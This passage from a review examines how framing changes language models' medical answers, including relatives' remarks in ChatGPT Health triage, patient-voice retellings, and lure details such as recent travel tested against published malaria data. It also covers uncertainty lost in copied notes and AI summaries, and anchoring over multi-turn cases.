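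The researchers tried two remedies. In a bias audit, they instructed the model to identify and ignore misleading cues before answering, which raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. They also tried showing the model one example of a biased prompt that had led to a wrong answer, which raised accuracy by 4.0 points on text questions and 24.9 on image questions. If these gains are averages over the three prompts, the better remedy for each type of question recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

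### Relatives who play down the symptoms

Patients also use these models without a clinician, and they often pass on what other people have told them. If the man with back pain asks a chatbot whether he needs a doctor, he may mention that his wife thinks he overdid it in the garden. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) studied such remarks in ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched this service in January 2026 to give the public guidance on their health, including how soon to see a doctor.

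The team wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added results such as vital signs and blood tests. They ran each of these 60 vignettes through ChatGPT Health under 16 conditions, varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and whether family or friends had played down the symptoms. The remark from family or friends came near the top of the vignette, straight after the patient's age and sex. For each of the 960 answers, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

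Three doctors decided the right level for each vignette beforehand. In half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels, usually "24 to 48 hours" and "emergency department now". In these borderline cases, the recommendation shifted from its baseline in 32 of 240 answers (13.3%) with the relatives' remark and in 8 of 240 (3.3%) without it.

The paper reports an odds ratio of 11.7 (95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), but the odds ratio from the raw counts is (32/208) ÷ (8/232), or about 4.5. The larger figure comes from a statistical model that compares versions of the same vignette. It can exceed the raw ratio when the advice changes much more easily for some vignettes than for others. The 10-percentage-point difference is a better measure of how often the advice changed.

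Of the 40 shifts, 21 were towards less urgent care, a narrow majority that the paper's summary stresses. Eight of the 40 occurred without a remark. Of the 32 that occurred with one, between 13 and 21 were towards less urgent care, and 30 stayed within the range the doctors had accepted. A reviewer's summary of the design includes false alarm as well as false reassurance, which would help explain shifts in both directions, but the paper describes only relatives and friends who minimised symptoms.

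The remarks had no detectable effect on cases with a single right answer. Among those that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, the service recommended too little urgency in 15 of 112 answers with the remark and 20 of 112 without it, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. When a reviewer asked about the contrast with borderline cases, Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that framing can more easily change the decision in borderline cases. The calculation above supports this explanation. A model that is 80% sure of its answer should change it only for a speaker who is right more than 80% of the time, but if the model is 55% sure, the speaker only needs to be right more than 55% of the time.

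According to the same supplement, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, the model whose accuracy fell by only 0.1 points after the neighbours' message. That message came after the model had given a diagnosis and mentioned that the neighbours had no training, whereas the relatives' remark was part of the patient's account from the start. Either difference could have affected the results, as could the number of borderline cases, so they don't show that a relative has more influence than a neighbour.

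In the *Peer Review File* published by *Nature Medicine*, one reviewer thought the prompts were unlike anything a real patient would write and objected that requiring the model to answer with a letter left it no room to hedge. The authors replied that they needed standard wording to isolate the effect of each remark, but acknowledged that they had not tried any other prompt. The same reviewer also said that the count of 960 answers made the test seem larger than it was, because most of the variations hardly changed the advice.

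The finding that drew the most attention was that ChatGPT Health failed to send 33 of 64 emergencies to the emergency department. The 33 failures came from only two scenarios, and 28 involved the same asthma attack. OpenAI told Medical Economics that the study did not reflect typical use, because the service is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It also told Pulse Today that it keeps updating the model.

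*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the objection about format. The researchers ran the 60 vignettes, without the relatives' remarks, on six other models. With the original prompt, the models understated the urgency in 17% of answers to the emergency vignettes. The figure was 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, and 21% when they asked for a single letter about the same rewritten cases. All the free answers that were marked as understating the urgency were classed as "24 to 48 hours", but many told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for instance, a glucose reading was high.

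The format alone cannot explain the relatives' effect, because Ramaswamy and colleagues used the same format with and without the remark. It may exaggerate the effect, since a slight change in urgency can change an answer from one letter to the next. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tried all 16 conditions on the symptoms-only versions of the two emergencies. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus recommended it in 7 of 16 answers for asthma and 9 of 16 for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Its answers varied especially when the relatives' remark was present. This framing may therefore influence some models' answers even in a true emergency.

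### The patient's own words

Patients can also change a model's answer by describing their illness in everyday language, without repeating anyone's opinion. *Same Illness, Different Voice* tested this on 1,000 exam cases. A language model retold each case in the voice of a clinician, a patient worried about money and work, and a patient who talks about family, tradition and the body in metaphors.

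The 12 models averaged 63.5% accuracy with the clinician's voice, 54.6% with the second and 53.1% with the third, so they gave 26% more wrong answers when the patient spoke. In one case, a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", where the clinical version reads "no hallucinations". Eight of 11 models chose Pick's disease from the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia from the patient's version, even though visual hallucinations are typical of that disease and the patient had denied having any.

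These errors can't be excused as deference to a knowledgeable speaker, because the patient offers no competing diagnosis. However, the patients' versions were more than twice as long, and most added relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The researchers found about the same loss of accuracy in longer and shorter retellings, and in those with more and fewer additions. In 84 of the retellings about money and work, the language model had attached the whole original case to the end of the patient's account, and accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than with the clinician's voice. Missing facts therefore can't account for the loss, though the extra material may still account for part of it.

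Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking removed only 14% of the gap, mostly by making them less accurate on the clinical version. It worked better to have the account rewritten as a clinical summary, with instructions to keep every symptom and drop the metaphors and money worries, and then have the model answer from the summary alone. In the 11 models that could do this reliably, the average loss in accuracy fell from 9.8 points to 4.7, and accuracy on the patients' versions rose by 3.9 points. Using a fixed form instead of a prose summary narrowed the gap about as much, but left the models 7.1 points less accurate than the prose summaries did.

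The rewriting step corrected 57% of the answers that a model had got right in the clinician's voice and wrong in the patient's, but it also turned 20% of the correct answers to patients' versions into wrong ones. The summaries sometimes contained plausible details that the patient had never mentioned, and the second step cannot detect them because it never receives the original account.

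## One added detail: when the framing is also evidence

Framing can also add a fact to the case. Suppose the referral letter for the man with back pain began with the skin infection he had a month ago. That would be framing, because the writer chose what to put first, but a recent skin infection is also a good reason to suspect a spinal abscess. Anyone who tests a model by adding a fact has to decide how much that fact should change the answer before calling the change an error.

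*Contextual Cue Susceptibility in Clinical AI* (Nadkarni and Omar, 2026) reports a test of this kind from Mount Sinai in New York. The researchers wrote 100 case families based on common complaints in general practice and urgent care, such as cough, chest pain and headache. Each family has two versions with the same four possible diagnoses. One version gives only the core symptoms, and the researchers set the most probable diagnosis as the correct answer. The other has the same correct answer but adds one vivid detail, such as a trip, a job or a relative's illness, that brings to mind a less likely diagnosis, which they call the lure.

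In one family of cases, a 22-year-old man has had fever, cough and aching muscles for five days. The correct answer is an upper respiratory tract infection, such as a cold. The added detail is that he came back from Nigeria about a week ago, and the lure is malaria.

### Clinicians and models on the same cases

The team tested 22 models and 47 clinician participants: 20 senior doctors, 17 trainees, eight medical students and two people in other roles. Each participant answered 24 cases, half with the added detail, from 21 of the families. The table gives results for those 21 families. The three strongest models were Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

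| | Chose the lure, no detail | Chose the lure, with detail | Correct, no detail | Correct, with detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.0% | 27.8% | 86.3% | 54.6% |
| All models | 1.4% | 84.9% | 90.9% | 12.4% |
| Three strongest models | 0.1% | 59.4% | 99.1% | 39.0% |

Every model chose the lure more often than the clinicians did. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 53.6%, and Gemma 4 26B, a small model from Google, chose it every time. Clinicians who chose the lure were less confident than those who answered correctly (3.4 against 3.9 on a five-point scale). In a sample of the models' answers, the share that were both confident and wrong rose from 16.6% without the added detail to 40.2% with it.

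Part of the gap may come from asking for a single choice. The researchers had set the models to give much the same answer each time, so a detail that raises a model's probability of malaria from 45% to 55% flips its answer completely. A group of 47 clinicians who were equally torn would split about evenly. A modest change in probability can therefore look like a complete reversal in a model but only a partial shift in a group of people.

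The effect is also much larger on the 21 families than on the full set. On all 100 families, the three strongest models chose the lure in 22.6% of answers without the detail and 50.7% with it. That is a rise of 28 percentage points, compared with 59 on the 21. The published figures imply a rise of about 20 points on the other 79 families, where the same models gave the correct answer only about 56% of the time without the detail. Either the models were bad at these cases or the official answers are debatable, and there is no outside check because the clinician participants did not answer these cases.

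The researchers switched off reasoning so that all the models ran under the same conditions. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, more reasoning protected GPT-5 against a misleading list of diagnoses. *LLMs fall short on clinical reasoning tasks* reports that reasoning models averaged 0.76 on a combined score of clinical reasoning, compared with 0.67 for other models. A hospital that leaves reasoning on might therefore see a smaller effect, though neither result concerns vivid details. The clinicians also deliberated only briefly, with a median time of 9 seconds for a correct answer and 12 seconds for the lure when the detail was present.

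### Three instructions

The standard instruction asked for the single most probable diagnosis. Another told the model to put base rates (how common each disease is among similar patients) first and not to let vivid details decide the diagnosis unless they materially changed the probability. The last told it to avoid missing rare or serious disease and to give substantial weight to warning signs and unusual exposures. These are the results for the three strongest models on all 100 families.

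| Instruction | Chose the lure, no detail | Chose the lure, with detail | Correct, with detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable diagnosis | 22.6% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Base rates first | 15.9% | 25.6% | 68.5% |
| Avoid missing serious disease | 42.2% | 73.5% | 23.5% |

The base-rate instruction cut the effect of the detail from 28 points to about 10. With the instruction, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 75% of the time whether or not the detail was there, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still fell from 70.5% to 62.0% when the detail was added.

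The instruction is easy to add, but the test can't show whether it led the models to weigh the details better or just ignore them. The instruction named travel, animal exposure, family history and occupation as examples of vivid details, the same kinds the researchers had added. They had also revised or removed every case in which the detail might have made the lure the right answer. A model that ignored all the details would therefore have scored as well as one that weighed each correctly. Telling the two apart requires cases in which the detail should change the answer.

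The instruction about serious disease has a different problem because it no longer asked for the most probable diagnosis. A model that picks malaria for a feverish man just back from Nigeria has arguably followed the instruction, but the scoring counts this as an error. Models also chose the lure more often under this instruction even without the added detail. Adding the detail raised that rate by 31 points, only slightly more than the 28 points under the standard instruction.

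### The odds of malaria

We can check the case of the man back from Nigeria against published data. TravelHealthPro's *UKHSA publishes travel-associated infections report* gives 1,629 cases of imported malaria in the UK in 2025, in a population of about 69 million. Even if only one person in 100 had a feverish respiratory infection that year, which is surely too few, that would be 690,000 people, more than 400 for every case of malaria. A doctor who hasn't been told about the travel can reasonably leave malaria off the list.

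*Imported diseases in travellers presenting to the emergency department* (Desmet, Henckaerts and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 253 patients who had a malaria blood test at a Belgian hospital after staying in a country with malaria. Of the 173 who had last been in sub-Saharan Africa, 38 (22%) had the disease, which gives odds of 38 to 135 (0.28). Compared with odds of less than 1 in 400, the trip multiplies the odds by more than 100. This comparison is crude because it mixes two countries and the Belgian doctors had already thought of malaria when they ordered the test. But even if the factor is ten times too high, the trip materially changes the probability, so it meets the exception in the base-rate instruction.

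The man's cough counts against malaria. In the Belgian data, 12.5% of patients with malaria had respiratory symptoms, compared with 36.6% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 0.34. Aching muscles slightly favour malaria, with a ratio of 1.35. The odds after both symptoms are

0.28 × 0.34 × 1.35 ≈ 0.13,

which is a probability of about 11%. Multiplying the ratios assumes that the two symptoms occur independently of each other in patients with malaria and in those without it. The ratio for respiratory symptoms is also imprecise, and its 95% interval (0.15 to 0.79) would put the probability anywhere from 5% to 23%.

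The starting figure matters even more. *High prevalence of malaria in a non-endemic setting among febrile episodes* (Garcia-Ruiz de Morales, Morcate and colleagues, 2021) covered 328 people who had a malaria test at a hospital near Madrid, most of them with links to Equatorial Guinea. *Regional Variation in Travel-related Illness acquired in Africa, March 1997–May 2011* (Mendelson, Han and colleagues, 2014) used records from specialist travel clinics. The last column shows the result of applying the Belgian ratios for cough and aching muscles to each group.

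| Group | Had malaria | After cough and aching muscles |
|---|---|---|
| Madrid, tourists and similar travellers | 2 of 25 (8%) | 4% |
| Belgium, back from sub-Saharan Africa | 38 of 173 (22%) | 11% |
| Madrid, residents who had visited friends and relatives | 68 of 176 (39%) | 22% |
| Travel clinics, fever after West Africa | 1,809 of 2,607 (69%) | 51% |

People who visit relatives often stay longer, in places with more malaria, and are less likely to take preventive tablets. In *Malaria imported into the UK*, they account for 626 of the 816 UK residents who caught the disease abroad in 2022. The travel clinics' figure is high partly because few people see a specialist for a cold. The Belgian figure may be closer to what an ordinary doctor would find. It is similar to the 22.6% in *Malaria relevance and diagnosis in febrile Burkina Faso travellers*, which covered 306 feverish adults from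 malaria-free countries who were living or travelling in Burkina Faso.

Malaria only has to be likelier than each of the other three answers to be the best one, and its main rival is a respiratory infection. The Madrid doctors diagnosed 108 cases of malaria and 79 upper respiratory infections, so malaria was more common before taking the cough into account. If everyone with a respiratory infection has respiratory symptoms and one in eight people with malaria does, as in Belgium, the odds of malaria against a respiratory infection become (108/79) × 0.125, or about 0.17. About 15% of such patients would then have malaria, and the rest a respiratory infection. The same calculation for travellers from West Africa at the specialist clinics, with 1,809 cases of malaria and 124 upper respiratory infections, gives malaria 65%. But the clinics also recorded 396 unspecified viral illnesses in that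 group, and adding these to the respiratory infections lowers malaria's share to 30%.

The timing doesn't settle the question. The man's fever began about two days after he got home. Children's Mercy's *Fever-Causing Diseases by Geographic Area* gives an incubation period of 6 to 30 days for the main African form of malaria, so only a very short trip would rule it out. Van Dessel, Vanbrabant and colleagues (2026), in *Fever in the Returning Traveler*, say that most fevers after travel come from common infections such as influenza and COVID-19. These infections may account for many of the unexplained fevers in these studies, since influenza was the main cause that blood tests found for such fevers in *Serologic Analysis of Returned Travelers with Fever, Sweden*.

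So the study's answer is probably right for a tourist with a cough in an ordinary emergency department, but doubtful for a man who spent a month with relatives, took no antimalarial tablets and then went to a specialist clinic. The example leaves out why the patient travelled and whether he took tablets. Nadkarni and Omar call malaria far less probable than a common viral illness, which is fair for the tourist but too strong for the other man. They also point out that the clinician participants chose the intended answer 86.3% of the time, but that was without the trip and the other added details. With them, the figure fell to 54.6%. This is one family out of 100, and the answers to many of the others may be sounder. That the models followed the detail more than clinicians did is a solid finding, but how often they were wrong to do so depends on whether the study's answers are right.

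### The likeliest diagnosis and the one to rule out first

A doctor who thinks the man probably has a cold should still test him for malaria that day, because missing malaria would do far more harm than an unnecessary test. A test is worth doing when the probability of the disease, multiplied by the harm of missing it, exceeds the cost and trouble of the test. If missing malaria is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary blood test, the threshold is 1%, and even the tourist, at 4%, is well above it.

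Medical guidance follows the same logic. Van Dessel and colleagues say that common infections remain more likely than exotic ones, and that travellers from areas with malaria need a prompt blood test. According to the *Fever* chapter of the CDC Yellow Book, an American handbook of travel medicine, doctors should look first for infections that are life-threatening, treatable or easy to pass on.

Desmet and colleagues describe what can happen otherwise. A patient went to a general practitioner after five days of shivering and weakness. The doctor prescribed paracetamol but did not order a malaria test. Four days later the patient arrived at the emergency department with fever and altered consciousness, and needed intensive care for severe malaria. He survived, as did everyone else in the study. Five of the 40 patients with malaria had seen a doctor before anyone considered the diagnosis.

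That general practitioner would have received full marks on a multiple-choice test for answering "upper respiratory infection", because the format has no room for "probably a cold, but test for malaria today". Multiple-choice tests can also hide weak reasoning. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* reports that 21 models named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the information, but were consistently bad at listing possible diagnoses earlier on.

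There is little sign that the models at Mount Sinai chose the lure out of caution. The researchers searched a sample of the models' explanations for language about risk and found it in only 2.6% of answers with the detail under the standard instruction. Clinicians rarely gave caution as their reason either. Of the 157 times they chose the lure in a case with the detail, their recorded reason was a wish to rule out a serious disease twice, anchoring on a detail 96 times, and a judgement that the lure was most probable 52 times.

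Removing framing can also affect the dangerous diagnosis. *Green Shielding* (2026) found that neutralising the wording of patients' questions made models' lists of diagnoses more selective, closer to the way doctors put their leading ideas first. A shorter list is easier to use, but it is more likely to omit a disease with an 11% chance.

### Which changes should matter

New material in a case is evidence if, among otherwise similar patients, it would appear more often with one diagnosis than with another. How vivid it is and where it appears in the letter don't matter. If it would appear equally often with each diagnosis, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probabilities should not change.

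| Change to the case | Effect it should have |
|---|---|
| Different order, tone or vocabulary, same facts | None |
| New fact, equally common with each diagnosis | None |
| New fact, more common with one diagnosis | Probabilities move by the likelihood ratio, and the top diagnosis changes only if another overtakes it |
| A colleague's opinion | Depends on how reliable the colleague is and what they know that the record lacks |
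| Request for dangerous diagnoses instead of likely ones | A different list, from the same probabilities |

The trip to Nigeria belongs in the third row. It should greatly raise the probability of malaria and add the blood test to the plan, even if a respiratory infection remains the leading diagnosis. A model that keeps the same first answer but never mentions malaria has failed, although counting only changed answers would classify it as stable. The patient-voice retellings in *Same Illness, Different Voice* belong mostly in the first row, except where they added relevant facts.

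The added length alone could also affect a model. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) controls for this by adding neutral text to some questions. Models did about as well with the neutral text as with the original question, but lost accuracy when the researchers added details of a patient's cultural identity and background. Even with this control, someone has to judge which added details are medically relevant, because a patient's country of birth can matter a great deal in diagnosing a chronic cough but not a sprained ankle.

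Whether a detail should change the diagnosis is a medical judgement that depends on the place. Clinicians who treat these illnesses where the model will run should make it, using local figures, before they see the model's answers. If they disagree about a detail, a test should accept either answer. In practice, the treating doctor should decide for each patient, because the doctor can ask why the patient travelled and whether he took his tablets. A hospital that attaches the base-rate instruction to every request has partly made that decision in advance for all its patients. If one of them is the man with back pain, the model might discount his skin infection as a merely vivid detail.

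## A diagnosis carried forward through notes and conversation turns

In experiments on language models so far, the slanted framing usually reached the model in a single message. A hospital record builds up over days, and as notes repeat a diagnosis, its caveats can drop out or more clinicians can seem to agree with it. The table follows a fictional 71-year-old woman with a clot in her lungs.

| Step | Text | What happened | Evidence for this step |
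|---|---|---|---|
| Triage line | "Breathless, possible pneumonia" | A nurse recorded a guess | Starting point |
| Admission note | "Possible pneumonia, start antibiotics" | A doctor took over the nurse's wording | Inferred from doctors' test orders in the veterans' study |
| Progress note, day 2 | "Possible pneumonia, continue antibiotics" | Another doctor copied the line | Measured for copied text in general |
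| Automatic summary, day 3 | "Admitted with pneumonia, on antibiotics" | The word "possible" dropped out | Measured in three language models |
| Model's answer, day 3 | "If pneumonia is not improving, consider a broader antibiotic" | The model treated the diagnosis as settled | Inferred from tests with clinicians' opinions |

By day three, pneumonia appears to have the support of a nurse, two doctors and a summary, although perhaps only the nurse made a judgement. No study seems to have followed one diagnosis through all five steps. The measurements come from different hospitals and models, so multiplying them would not give a meaningful risk for the whole chain.

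Early pneumonia diagnoses are often wrong. *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department* (Simon, Fuge and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,385 adults whom emergency doctors at a German university hospital had diagnosed with pneumonia. The diagnosis was the same at discharge in 663 of them, or 48% (the paper prints 52%). Another 150 turned out to have a heart condition. The hospital is a transplant centre with unusually complicated patients, and the paper cites studies elsewhere in which 70% to 88% of such diagnoses were confirmed. But the 48% could also overstate how many diagnoses were correct, because a discharge diagnosis may be an early label that nobody questioned.

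Clinicians may not record their doubts about a diagnosis in the notes. In *Pneumonia diagnosis performance in the emergency department*, some emergency clinicians preferred to call their diagnosis an impression, and many said their main aim was to treat the patient and decide where to send them. A ward doctor who reads "pneumonia" in the notes can't tell that the writer meant an impression.

### Copied notes

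Clinicians routinely copy text from earlier notes. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million clinical notes duplicated earlier text about the same patient. About half of the duplicated text came from notes by the same clinician and half from notes by others.

Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste*, analysed 60,127 progress notes from one American intensive care unit. Trainee doctors had copied 50% of the text in their notes and typed or dictated 16%, and the rest came from templates. A reviewer then checked 173 trainee notes from 2022. The assessment and plan, where doctors state the diagnosis, contained copied text in every note. In 46% of the notes, some of the copied text in that section came from another author.

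The reviewer found 521 errors in the copied text, in 86% of the notes. Most were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan. Only 58 were statements that were no longer true, the kind of error closest to diagnostic momentum. These were slightly more common later in a patient's stay and in notes with more copying. The reviewer did not check typed text for comparison or count diagnoses that stayed in the notes after the evidence stopped supporting them.

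Copying a line word for word preserves "possible", but it makes an old judgement look new. People are more likely to drop the word when they retype the line from memory or say it aloud at handover, as happened when a trainee's guess about heart failure became part of an elderly woman's medical history. These studies did not measure how often that happens.

### Where "possible" drops out

Automatic summaries provide the most direct evidence of lost uncertainty. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) used a program to mark 9,184 statements in 1,200 hospital documents, along with the words that showed how sure the writer was, such as "no evidence of", "likely", "possible" or "rule out". Three language models then summarised the documents for a handover. One version of the task included an instruction to keep uncertain statements uncertain. The table converts the published rates into outcomes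 per 100 marked statements.

| Model | Instructions | Left out | Kept at the same certainty | Became definite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Plain | 45 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Keep uncertainty | 32 | 42 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain | 50 | 23 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Keep uncertainty | 38 | 39 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Plain | 47 | 24 | 20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Keep uncertainty | 41 | 33 | 17 |

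The rows don't add up to 100 because some statements changed by a smaller amount or fell outside these categories. With the extra instruction, the models kept many more statements intact, largely because they left fewer out. The number of statements that became definite fell by only three to six in 100.

When the researchers asked Gemini how certain a statement was, it chose the right level 78% of the time, so it could often identify the kind of wording it dropped from summaries. But about a third of the marked statements were plain negations such as "no pneumonia", and the published summary results don't separate these from "possible". The marking program also made mistakes, and reviewers confirmed 82% of a sample of its marks. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

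In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) took 300 real hospital records and had a language model add to each a diagnosis that appeared nowhere in it, worded as an open possibility. A second model then summarised the patient's stay. The summaries included the added diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when the disease often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% when it rarely does. They almost always kept the uncertainty, and at most 0.6% stated the diagnosis as confirmed.

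The difference may come partly from the measurements. Du and colleagues counted a statement as definite when the summary dropped its uncertainty phrase, so they might have missed doubt expressed elsewhere in the summary. The diagnoses that Liu and colleagues added also had no support in the record, such as the cough and course of antibiotics that accompany a real "possible pneumonia", so caution was reasonable in the second model's output.

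An unsupported diagnosis can still cause harm when it is labeled "possible". A clinician reviewed 24 of the cases and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were unsupported. Seven of those reached the summary, and the clinician thought five could lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. Standard measures of summary quality showed no detectable change.

Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when AI-written summaries accumulate in a record. When these made up half of the text, the next summary was modestly less accurate, scoring 0.43 to 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than when copied human text or boilerplate took up the same space. Having a model reword copied notes did no measurable harm, so the problem lay in what the AI summaries contained.

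AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, could change a diagnosis even earlier. *Beyond human ears* reports that some studies found invented content at rates of around 1% to 3%, and that this content can include diagnoses nobody made. All six products in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left out some information. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a cardiology clinic describes a draft that advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only talked about their cancer history.

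An AI scribe could similarly turn a spoken "might be pneumonia" into "pneumonia", but these evaluations did not measure that. The 31 physicians in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* rated 356 drafts for accidental inclusions, omissions, hallucinations and bias, but had no separate category for changes in certainty.

The claim that a missing "possible" changes the next model's answer is also an inference. In the experiment by Lopez and colleagues, the statement of doubt that helped GPT-4o also included an instruction not to let the clinician's reasoning affect its conclusions. One "possible" in a long record is a much weaker signal.

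### Three notes, one judgement

Suppose that a first diagnosis of pneumonia is right 48% of the time, as in the German hospital. Two more doctors examine the woman afresh, and each is twice as likely to diagnose pneumonia in a patient who has it as in one who doesn't. If both diagnose it, and their mistakes are independent, the odds of pneumonia are

(0.48/0.52) × 2 × 2 ≈ 3.7,

which is a probability of 79%. If both doctors simply copy the first note, they would write the same words whatever illness she had. Each copy then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability stays at 48%. The three notes may look identical in both situations.

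Record software can help distinguish copied diagnoses from typed ones. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) describes stored data that identify the source note of each copied passage. A hospital could use these data to count the notes in which the author typed the diagnosis. This would only roughly indicate how many separate judgements were made, because one doctor may examine the patient, agree and copy the line, while another may retype a colleague's conclusion without checking it.

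### A model that keeps its own first diagnosis

A model's earlier answers stay in the conversation, much as copied lines stay in a record. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models revise those answers. Doctors wrote 20 difficult cases of blood cancer and related disease, each in three rounds: an outpatient visit, tests on the ward, and detailed laboratory and genetic results. The 32 models had to request information one item at a time and give a diagnosis in each round. The table covers the 630 model-case pairs with diagnoses in both the first and last rounds.

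| First-round diagnosis | Fully correct in last round | Not fully correct in last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct (307) | 151 | 156 |
| Not fully correct (323) | 111 | 212 |

Braitsch and colleagues interpret the 212 as a sign of anchoring. But 216 of the 323 imperfect first diagnoses were partially correct, and the required answer became more specific each round. In one case it went from "acute leukemia" to a relapsed subtype after a transplant. A model could therefore name the right disease throughout and still be counted in the right-hand column. The researchers found that most of the 156 deteriorations were failures to add this kind of detail.

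If first and last diagnoses were unrelated, both groups would finish with about 42% fully correct. The actual figures were 49% after a correct first diagnosis and 34% after an imperfect one. Persistence could explain that gap, but so could easy cases and strong models, which tend to produce correct answers in both rounds.

A clearer failure occurred with a 56-year-old woman who had received a stem cell transplant for a bone marrow disorder and now had a fever, a dry cough and low oxygen. Pneumonia was a reasonable first diagnosis, but her low blood counts meant that the original disease might have returned. By the last round, the correct answer was a relapse together with fungal pneumonia. Qwen3 Next 80B, a model from Alibaba, kept infection as its diagnosis in all three rounds. Its final answer named a fungus, a bacterium and influenza, and none of its three alternatives was a relapse. It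 proposed a bone marrow biopsy to look for a dangerous overreaction of the immune system, not a relapse. The infection was real and its treatment was sensible, which may have made the diagnosis look complete.

Models may also keep a diagnosis because they seek less information as a case progresses. They made an average of 7.5 requests for information in the first round and 1.8 in the last, where they obtained only 26% of what was available. Qwen3 Next made 1.1 requests in the last round and corrected one of its 14 imperfect first diagnoses. Claude Opus 4.5 made 3.0 and corrected all six of its imperfect first diagnoses. Some models' written reasoning also refers to grades for their earlier answers, an artificial feature of the test, since doctors on a ward don't receive such grades. A grade of "partially correct" could encourage a model to keep a diagnosis.

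### When the evidence arrives by itself

In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the need for the model to ask for information. Their test, MINT, presents each of its 1,035 cases over several turns. In one version, the model receives the question and answer options first and is told to wait until it has enough information before answering, though it can revise its answer later. In the other, it receives the question only after all the evidence.

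More than 55% of first answers came within the first two turns, and many were wrong. If an early answer has no lasting effect, a model should do equally well in both versions by the end. The table gives the percentage correct on the 600 MedQA cases.

| Model | First answer | Final answer, question first | Answer, question last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.5% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.4% | 88.8% | 86.0% |
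| Med42-70B | 38.5% | 68.3% | 79.0% |
| Med42-8B | 38.7% | 48.9% | 62.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.8% | 32.4% | 57.0% |

GPT-5-mini recovered almost completely. It changed a wrong answer to the right one in 20.0% of cases and did the reverse in 1.7%. Helpful revisions outnumbered harmful ones in nine of the 11 models on these cases. MedGemma-1.5-4B hardly improved on its first answers, and its final score was 25 points lower than when the question came last. Some of that gap may come from the instructions, which told models to repeat their previous answer if they chose to wait after answering. MedGemma also gave no final answer in 12% of cases when the question came first.

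Early laboratory results made GPT-5-mini answer sooner but had little effect on its accuracy. Its first answers were correct about 77% of the time wherever the results appeared, and its final answers were correct 94% to 97% of the time.

MINT gives models the decisive finding whether or not they request it, along with a list of answers that includes the correct one, while Braitsch and colleagues gave them neither. A model that readily revises its diagnosis when given a contrary result may therefore still miss a relapse if it never requests the test. Similarly, doctors at the veterans' hospitals who read "heart failure" ordered fewer tests for clots.

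### Useful continuity or momentum

Most pneumonia diagnoses were right in the other studies that Simon and colleagues cite, and a doctor who started over every morning would waste time and might lose good information. Steinkamp and colleagues suggest that duplication is an adaptive response to how record systems work. Copying may not save time, however, since Grattan and colleagues cite research in outpatient clinics where it did not help doctors finish their notes sooner. Mistakes can also harm patients. *Comparing clinical assessments of pneumonia to bronchoalveolar lavage results* cites higher 30-day mortality among patients whose initial pneumonia diagnosis was wrong, although their true illnesses may also have been more dangerous.

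Wrong diagnoses should disappear faster than correct ones. The number of diagnoses that persist doesn't show whether this happens, because it includes correct diagnoses, which should persist. Suppose 70 of 100 patients labeled "possible pneumonia" have it. If the label is still there on day three for 95% of those patients and 90% of the others, its survival raises the probability of pneumonia only from 70% to 71%. If it survives for just 30% of the others, the probability rises to 88%, and the next doctor has good reason to trust the label.

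Measuring this would require independently checking the final diagnosis and knowing when contrary evidence arrived. The reviewer in the intensive care study compared copied text with scans, laboratory results and orders. A similar review could record how long "pneumonia" stayed in the notes after a scan showed a clot, and whether it stayed longer when doctors copied the assessment than when they wrote it themselves.

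## Doctor first or model first: a randomised trial

In a randomised trial, Everett and colleagues compared doctors' use of a language model before and after forming their own view of a patient. Lopez and colleagues later used real doctors' notes from the trial to test GPT-4o.

The trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025 with 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 still in training. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had customised only through its standing instructions. It analysed the case, compared its assessment with the clinician's in a table, and criticised both sets of diagnoses.

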